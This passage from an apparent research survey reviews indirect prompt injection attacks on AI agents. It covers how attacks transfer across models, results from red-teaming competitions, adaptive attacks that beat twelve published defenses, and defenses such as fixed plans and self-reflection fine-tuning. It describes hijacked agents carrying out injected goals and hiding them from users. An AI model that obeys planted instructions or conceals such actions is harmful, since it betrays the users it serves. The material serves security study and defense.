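RL-Hammer won only on GPT-5-nano, where its 25% success rate came from succeeding on both banking pairs and failing on all six pairs from other domains. Its attacker had learned something about banking tasks that didn't transfer to other domains, much as Hofer and colleagues' wrappers for GPT-5 failed in Travel. AutoInject's suffixes worked far better on GPT-4o-mini than on the model they came from.

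### Attacks written by people

The largest transfer experiment used attacks that people had written. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gray Swan competition whose scenarios OpenAI later used to test GPT-Red. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues) reports a similar success rate for an earlier competition, with over 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attacks on 22 models.

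The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools (18), write code (15) or operate a computer through screenshots (8). Each began partway through a conversation, with one slot for the injection. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action the injection had to cause, so they had more information than most real attackers. The action was always related to the agent's current work. For instance, the injection had to make an agent sorting e-mail mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model checked that the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it.

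Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted toward the final results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Which techniques worked also depended on the websites and tools the agent used. When Dziemian and colleagues ranked techniques separately for tool use, coding and computer use, the top three for each had almost no overlap.

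For the transfer experiment, they sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which gave 2,679 attacks. They reran these on the 13 models and two others. Overall, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. But the results depended heavily on where an attack came from:

| Attacks that had broken | ASR on Claude Opus 4.5 | ASR on other models |
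|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | Not a transfer test | 44% to 81% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that worked on a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit a fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, and that many models share such weaknesses.

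The choice of scenarios may account for part of this transfer. The attacks on Opus 4.5 come from the minority of scenarios in which anyone broke it. If those scenarios are easy to attack, ordinary attacks would also break other models in them. Comparing attacks from different sources within the same scenario would remove this effect. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on the next, which would make the attacks look more transferable than if people had developed them separately for each model.

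Some attack texts worked almost unchanged across many scenarios and models. Dziemian and colleagues linked successful attacks that had very similar embeddings and found five groups that spanned at least three scenarios. The largest group contains 63 attacks, all from one participant, which present the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. It covers 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

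This measures how widely the template worked, not how reliably. Twenty-one scenarios and nine models make 189 combinations, so 63 attacks can cover at most a third of them. Hofer and colleagues' universal injections also succeeded widely but unreliably on GPT-5.

### Testing the explanations

A simple account of the competition results is that models differ in how resistant they are and attacks in how strong they are. Suppose an attack of strength $a$ works on model $m$ whenever $a$ exceeds the model's resistance $\rho_m$. Then

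$$P(t \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \rho_t \le \rho_s \\[4pt] \dfrac{P(a > \rho_t)}{P(a > \rho_s)} & \text{if } \rho_t > \rho_s \end{cases}$$

If models differed only in how resistant they are, every attack that breaks the more resistant of two models would also break the other, while only some would transfer in the opposite direction. Real agents behave somewhat randomly, so the transfer rate from the more resistant model to the less resistant one would be high but below 100%. The attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 fit this pattern, as do those from GPT-Red. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on earlier GPT-5 models, the attacks succeeded much more often, in some cases nearly twice as often. In the opposite direction, the competition's original attacks all failed on GPT-5.6.

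RL-Hammer's results contradict this account, which implies that transfer should work in at least one direction between any two models. The attacker trained on GPT-4o had no success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the one trained on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded only 2% of the time on GPT-4o, even though each was highly effective on its own target. Attackers trained on GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet also reached only 2% on each other's targets. These models must have different weaknesses. GPT-Red's results also suggest this, since its attacks on one of nine fixed targets didn't always work on the other eight.

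The two sets of results may differ because the attacks were developed differently. Competition participants typically combined about four techniques in one attempt and often moved from model to model. RL-Hammer refines one pattern against a particular target for thousands of runs, and its reward does not favor patterns that also work on models not used in training.

#### Model family and shared training data

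Model family affects transfer most when the attack is a token string. Models in a family usually share much of their training data and a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Another company's model may split the same string differently and so receive a sequence that the search never tested. Different tokenizers can't always prevent transfer, since Hofer and colleagues cite the jailbreaking method RAILS as transferring between them.

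The evidence is mixed on whether readable injections transfer better between models of the same family. The attacker trained on Meta-SecAlign-8B succeeded in 99% of cases against the 70-billion-parameter version, which had learned to resist injections in a similar way. But the attacker trained on GPT-5-mini never succeeded against GPT-5, and the one trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash did better against GPT-4o-mini than the one trained on GPT-4o. Similar safety training may matter more for transfer than having the same developer.

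None of these experiments varies only the training data. Chen and colleagues speculate that their liturgical suffixes exploit regularities in the text that all language models learn from, but they note that the suffixes may have come from examples in the attacker's prompt.

#### The capability gap

A large gap in capability between the source and target models may also limit transfer. Within the Qwen family, the ASR of the universal strings fell slowly as the target grew, from 36.0% on the 32-billion-parameter model to 29.6% on the 235-billion-parameter model. The drop to under 2% on GPT-5-mini is much steeper, and size alone is unlikely to explain it.

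General ability also predicts resistance poorly. Across the competition's models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between ASR and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science (−0.31, not statistically significant with 13 models). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%. Extended reasoning seems to help a little. It lowered the rerun attacks' ASR from 35% to 30% on Kimi K2, and the universal strings' ASR from 29.6% to 22.3% on Qwen3-235B.

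#### Plain language and token noise

Hofer and colleagues' noisy strings rarely transferred between model families, while many of RL-Hammer's readable injections did. The difference may be due to the models used to develop the attacks, rather than to every model understanding plain language. The strings came from a model with four billion parameters, while most of the successful readable injections came from attackers trained on much stronger models.

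The first two rows of RL-Hammer's table help to separate these factors. Injections from the attacker trained only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct transferred about as badly as token noise, succeeding in at most 2% of cases against every commercial model except Claude 4 Sonnet. When Wen and colleagues added Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model of the same size trained to resist injections, ASR rose from 2% to 41% on GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 36% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both attackers wrote readable injections, and both trained only on small models. For an attacker who can practice only on small open models, a resistant one seems the better choice, although neither attacker succeeded against GPT-5.

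## Attacks against defended agents

An attack that worked on an agent may fail once developers add defenses. To measure how much protection a defense gives, a tester needs an adaptive attack, which is optimized against that particular defense. The search for an adaptive attack runs on the defended agent from the start.

### Four kinds of defense

One approach is to train the model to resist injections. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy trains a model to rank the sources of its instructions, with the system message at the top and outside data at the bottom. SecAlign uses preference optimization, which TrajRed uses to train an attacker, to make responses that follow the user more likely than responses that follow an injection. Its successor, Meta-SecAlign, also gives untrusted text a separate role in the transcript and places the training injections at random positions. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*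 (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Meta-SecAlign's training examples came from a general instruction-following dataset and didn't involve sequences of tool calls.

A filter checks text before the agent reads it. Some filters block a suspicious tool result entirely, while others remove only the suspicious part. A developer can add a filter without changing the agent's model, but a false alarm can remove information that the user's task depends on. Trained attackers can also get past detectors.

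Other defenses set the plan before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. CaMeL works out the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, then enforces rules about how untrusted data may be used. IPIGuard builds a graph of the dependencies between tool calls in advance. For the question about the networking event, the plan would contain a calendar search and an answer, so the injection could not add a step that sends an e-mail.

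The agent can also ask the user to confirm before it does something sensitive. A user who only wanted to know who was coming to the event would probably refuse if the agent asked to send a greeting to a stranger. Confirmation works only if the agent asks at the right moments and the user reads the question.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses. Three change the prompt, three train the model, four filter text, and two run a hidden check for signs that the input has diverted the model. Two defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the researchers tested two others on tasks without tools, so the evidence about agents comes from the remaining eight.

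For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best. On AgentDojo, they used their evolutionary search on 80 cases from the Slack, Travel and Workspace suites, with up to 800 runs of the target per case. Elsewhere, they mostly used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning and gave it the method section of the paper describing the defense.

The table covers Meta-SecAlign-70B and two defenses that change the prompt. Spotlighting uses delimiters to help the model tell trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool result. In each cell, the first figure is the ASR of AgentDojo's "important message" template, and the second is the share of cases in which the search found a working injection.

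| Model | No added defense | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

Some of the increase comes from extra attempts, since the template is a single text and the search could try hundreds. But the search rarely needed that many. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, half of the successful searches found a working injection within 37 runs. The median was 14 for Llama-3.3 70B, the model from which Meta-SecAlign-70B was made. Meta's training multiplied the median number of runs by about 2.6 but hardly changed whether the search succeeded. The prompting defenses added even fewer runs, raising the median on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 14.

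The lowest attack success rates for the prompting defenses also overstate how well they worked against templates. Spotlighting reduced the template's success on Gemini 2.5 Pro by only two percentage points. The 1% success rate in the table comes from combining spotlighting with Meta-SecAlign-70B, which already resisted 95% of these attacks.

GPT-5 mini is the exception. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than one would expect from chance in the choice of the 80 cases. However, the search ran only once per case, and its results vary a lot when it is repeated. Nasr and colleagues believe that running several searches in parallel would break this model too, but they didn't test this, and their searches usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 runs.

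### Human attackers on the same defenses

The competition that Nasr and colleagues ran offered $20,000 in prizes and shared 29 scenarios with the search. Participants collectively succeeded in all 29, compared with 69% for the search. Much of this advantage comes from hundreds of people being able to attempt each scenario, while the search had one run. Three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

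Each defended setup also had an undefended version with the same user task, injected goal and models. Participants were not told which version had a defense. The share of successful submissions was higher with Spotlighting than without it on four of six models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it was 43.7% with Spotlighting and 28.8% without. On Grok 4 it was lower with Spotlighting, at 2.7% compared with 10.9%. An effective defense should have lowered the rates more consistently. But these results don't show that Spotlighting makes agents more vulnerable, because they cover a single pair of task and goal, and people may have reused what they learned on one version when attacking the other.

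### What a defense evaluation can establish

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defense works, just as it is weak evidence that an undefended model is secure. Even if a strong adaptive attack fails, that doesn't prove the defense works, since another attacker might succeed. They recommend that developers try to break their own defenses by hand, release the code, and tell outside testers how the defenses work.

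They also see a parallel with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of manipulated images gave little protection against new ones. Training helped only when developers optimized fresh attacks throughout, and then only against the kind of attack they had used. The same reasoning favors training the attacker and target together over training the target once on a collection of old injections.

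These tests don't account for the resources an attacker needs. Nasr and colleagues leave them out deliberately, arguing that a defense isn't secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. In practice, a defense that makes attacks require more resources may still be worth having, but the omission matters little when the median search needs 37 runs. A stronger objection is that the search reads the target's response after each run, which real attackers often can't do.

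### Why the figures for Meta-SecAlign differ so much

Reported success rates against Meta-SecAlign run from 0% to 99%. The choice of attack accounts for much of this range, as Yin and colleagues found when they ran several attacks on the 8-billion-parameter version. They used the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, to write the injections in every attack below the first two rows:

| Attack | InjecAgent | 13 datasets without tools |
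|---|---|---|
| The bare request | 0% | 4% |
| A stronger template | 1% | 7% |
| TAP | 3% | 11% |
| PAIR | 1% | 16% |
| Rewriting with a list of strategies | 4% | 21% |
| RL-Hammer | 98% | 48% |
| PISmith | 99% | 87% |

A developer who stopped after the first five attacks would have concluded that this model was almost immune on InjecAgent. The search methods might have done better with a stronger attacker model, as TAP did when Hofer and colleagues gave it GPT-5.

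Chen and colleagues attacked the 70-billion-parameter version on the hardest AgentDojo tasks. Five of the six templates never worked, and the sixth succeeded in 3.1% of cases. AutoInject succeeded in 21.9%. These percentages match one and seven successes in 32 cases, so AutoInject's true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 39%.

That is still far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached on the same model. They didn't restrict their test to the hardest tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their injections, is a much stronger attacker than AutoInject's small model. The difference in query budget (800 runs versus 260) probably mattered less, since most of the searches that succeeded ended well before 260 runs. Running both attacks on the same cases would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of tasks.

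The near-perfect results for RL-Hammer and PISmith come from InjecAgent, which tests a single decision. Yin and colleagues left the 8-billion-parameter version out of their AgentDojo experiment because it completes too few tasks. In tests by Wang and colleagues without an attack, it completed only 24% of AgentDojo's user tasks. The "important message" template hijacked it in 0.95% of cases, but an agent this limited would fail at many injected goals even if it tried to carry them out. Its training does help against this template, since the model it was built on, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, completed a similar share of user tasks (28%) but was hijacked in 7.6% of cases.

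The same attack on the same model and benchmark can give different results. RL-Hammer succeeded in 98% of attempts on InjecAgent when Yin and colleagues ran it, but in 69.5% of cases when Wang and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues trained a different attacker model for 20 passes over the data, half as many as Wen and colleagues had originally used. The attacker was still improving when training ended, with its highest success rate on the last pass and an average of 62.1% over the last five. The 69.5% therefore probably underestimates what RL-Hammer can do against this model.

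### Usefulness and resistance

A defense that blocked every tool result would stop all injections but make the agent useless. Yin and colleagues therefore measured both usefulness and resistance to attack for seven defenses, adding each one separately to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. None of the seven kept the model useful while making it resistant to PISmith.

The test used the 13 datasets without tools, so it covers tasks such as answering questions and summarizing documents, not agents. The injections were meant to change the model's answer, for example by making it add an advertisement or pretend that a server had failed. Without a defense, the model's accuracy was 74% and PISmith succeeded in 92% of attempts.

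A warning about embedded instructions, prompt sandwiching, and PromptArmor, which has another model remove injections, all left accuracy at 73% or 74% and PISmith's success rate at 91% or 92%. DataFilter, which deletes suspicious text, cut the success rate to 49% but lowered accuracy to 63%. The three detectors in the test lowered accuracy by 2 to 19 percentage points.

DataFilter's averages hide a large difference between datasets:

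| Dataset | Accuracy without defense | Accuracy with DataFilter | PISmith's success with DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four question-answering and summary datasets | 99% to 100% | 98% to 99% | 67% to 82% |
| Code completion | 61% | 21% | 16% |
| Finding a passage in a long text | 100% | 34% | 5% |

DataFilter was most protective on the tasks where it also interfered most with what the user had asked for. It may be deleting so much text from long inputs that it removes the information the agent needs along with the injection. On the shorter tasks, it preserved the model's usefulness but stopped only a minority of the attacks.

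Filters can reduce the usefulness of agents just as much. In the AgentDojo tests by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the user tasks with no defense and between 39% and 72% with a filter, depending on which of the four was used. Defensive training doesn't necessarily reduce usefulness. Meta-SecAlign-70B completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Llama-3.3 70B, although the search found successful attacks against both models in nearly every case.

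### Does an attack on one defense work on another?

Whether attacks found against one defense also work against others is largely unmeasured. If they do, an attacker would not need to know which defense an agent uses. Nasr and colleagues ran a new search for each combination of model and defense, and they don't report trying the injections found against one defense on the others. Yin and colleagues also report only attacks aimed at the defense they were testing.

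The indirect evidence is mixed. Nasr and colleagues saw no difference between the types of attack that worked with and without the prompting defenses, which suggests that many attacks would carry over. But the injections AgentVigil had found earlier mostly failed on an agent with prompt sandwiching, while a new search on that agent succeeded on most combinations. Both findings could be correct if the same types of attack work on defended agents but need different wording.

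The attacker that RL-Hammer trained against Meta-SecAlign-8B had some success against GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained with the instruction hierarchy, but none against GPT-5. These models differ in much more than their defenses. A cleaner test would put several defenses on the same model and try each set of successful injections on all of them. This would take little extra work, because the injections already exist.

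### Fixed plans remove the usual route

An ordinary agent chooses each action after reading the earlier tool results. If $u$ is the user's request, $o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}$ are the tool results so far and $a_t$ is the next action, then

$$a_t = f(u, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$$

An injection in any of these results can change $a_t$. A defense that fixes the plan chooses all the tools in advance:

$$(\text{tool}_1, \dots, \text{tool}_n) = f(u)$$

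The tool results no longer appear on the right-hand side, so no amount of optimization lets an injection add a tool call to the plan.

For this reason, Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL, IPIGuard and similar defenses out of their experiments. Their attack was certain to fail against these defenses in most of the scenarios they had selected. The 12 defenses they tested therefore don't include the kind that seems most likely to withstand these attacks. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing that kind on tasks where the agent's next step depends partly on what it reads.

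Fixed plans also handle those tasks badly. If a user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, no program can write the plan before reading the list. Chen and colleagues argue that fixed plans give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. Yin and colleagues add that the accompanying security rules are hard to write for varied tasks and assume clearly defined tool calls.

A fixed plan also does not determine the contents of each call. Suppose the user asks the agent to e-mail the organizer of the networking event, and the organizer's address is in the calendar entry. An outsider who can edit the entry could change the address without adding a step to the plan. Preventing this requires further rules about which data may go into which call, such as those in CaMeL.

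### Asking before acting

Chen and colleagues observed that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting. AgentDojo is designed for agents that act at once, so this broke the test set-up. The researchers suggest that training models to ask for confirmation before sensitive actions may be an effective defense. They don't report an attack success rate for this model, so it is unclear how much protection the questions would give. Questions also stopped many of the attacks that Hofer and colleagues tried on GPT-5.

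In a benchmark, nobody replies when the agent asks the user a question, so asking always stops the attack and may also stop the user's task. A real user, however, might say yes. In one training example from Wang and colleagues, an injection told the agent to create a folder in a protected location, and the agent asked the user whether to go ahead. They treat this as a failure because it presents the attacker's instruction as a legitimate step. A question protects the user better if it makes clear that the request came from a document the agent read.

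### Self-reflection fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues published the most encouraging recent result for training in October 2026. Their method teaches an agent to explain why following an injection would be a mistake, using its own errors as examples. It has four stages:

1. **Plant injections.** The researchers take recorded tasks that an agent completed correctly and insert an injection into some of the tool results. The correct actions stay the same.
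2. **Collect the agent's responses.** At each step, the agent they want to train proposes three actions, some of which follow the injection.
3. **Write a reflection.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 restates the user's goal, identifies the injection and compares the correct action with the agent's mistakes and their likely consequences.
4. **Fine-tune.** The agent learns to write the reflection and then take the correct action.

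If $H$ is the transcript so far, $C$ the reflection and $a$ the correct action, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_\theta(C \mid H) - \log P_\theta(a \mid H, C)$$

The training set contained 3,698 task records based on 402 user tasks. Claude had the injection's location when it wrote the reflections, but the trained agent has to find the injection from the transcript alone.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new RL-Hammer attacker against each model. The table shows the success rate on 100 InjecAgent cases after the last pass, averaged over two training runs for the models in the first three rows:

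| Target | Based on Llama-3.1-8B | Based on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.5% | 59.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 69.5% | – |
| Self-reflection fine-tuning | 17.5% | 17.0% |
| Reflections without the agent's mistakes | – | 65.0% |
| Correct actions without reflections | – | 60.0% |

Fine-tuning on correct actions alone gave no protection against this attack, even though the training data contained many injections. Adding reflections that explained the user's goal and identified the injection didn't help either. Fine-tuning helped only when the reflections also covered the agent's mistakes.

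The protection also depends on the agent writing out its reasoning when it runs. The "important message" template hijacked the trained Qwen3-8B agent in 1.05% of AgentDojo cases, but in 14.3% with its reasoning switched off, compared with 17.0% for the untrained model. After training, the Llama agent completed more of AgentDojo's user tasks when not under attack (37%, up from 28%), but the Qwen agent completed fewer (52%, down from 61%).

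The only adaptive test used RL-Hammer on InjecAgent, and the AgentDojo results come from a single fixed template. The attacker's success against the fine-tuned Llama agent peaked at 26.5% on pass 13 and then declined, so longer training of the same kind might not have helped. But RL-Hammer tends to settle on one pattern and may have settled on a poor one. PISmith, which keeps its attacker exploring, or a search with a strong attacker model would be a harder test. PIPETTE's hardened agents still need such a test too.

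### Developers' figures for recent models

Developers' own results under automated adaptive attack are hard to compare because developers count successes differently. OpenAI reports that under 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded with the surrounding safeguards off. *AutoPI* cites a Google DeepMind result for Gemini 3.8 Flash in which an adaptive attacker succeeded in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts.

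The second figure could correspond to a wide range of success rates per attempt. If the attempts were independent and every scenario equally hard, the rate $p$ would satisfy

$$1 - (1-p)^{150} = 0.40 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.34\%$$

If instead the attack always worked in 40% of the scenarios and never in the others, the rate would be 40%. The two developers' results therefore don't show which model is more resistant.
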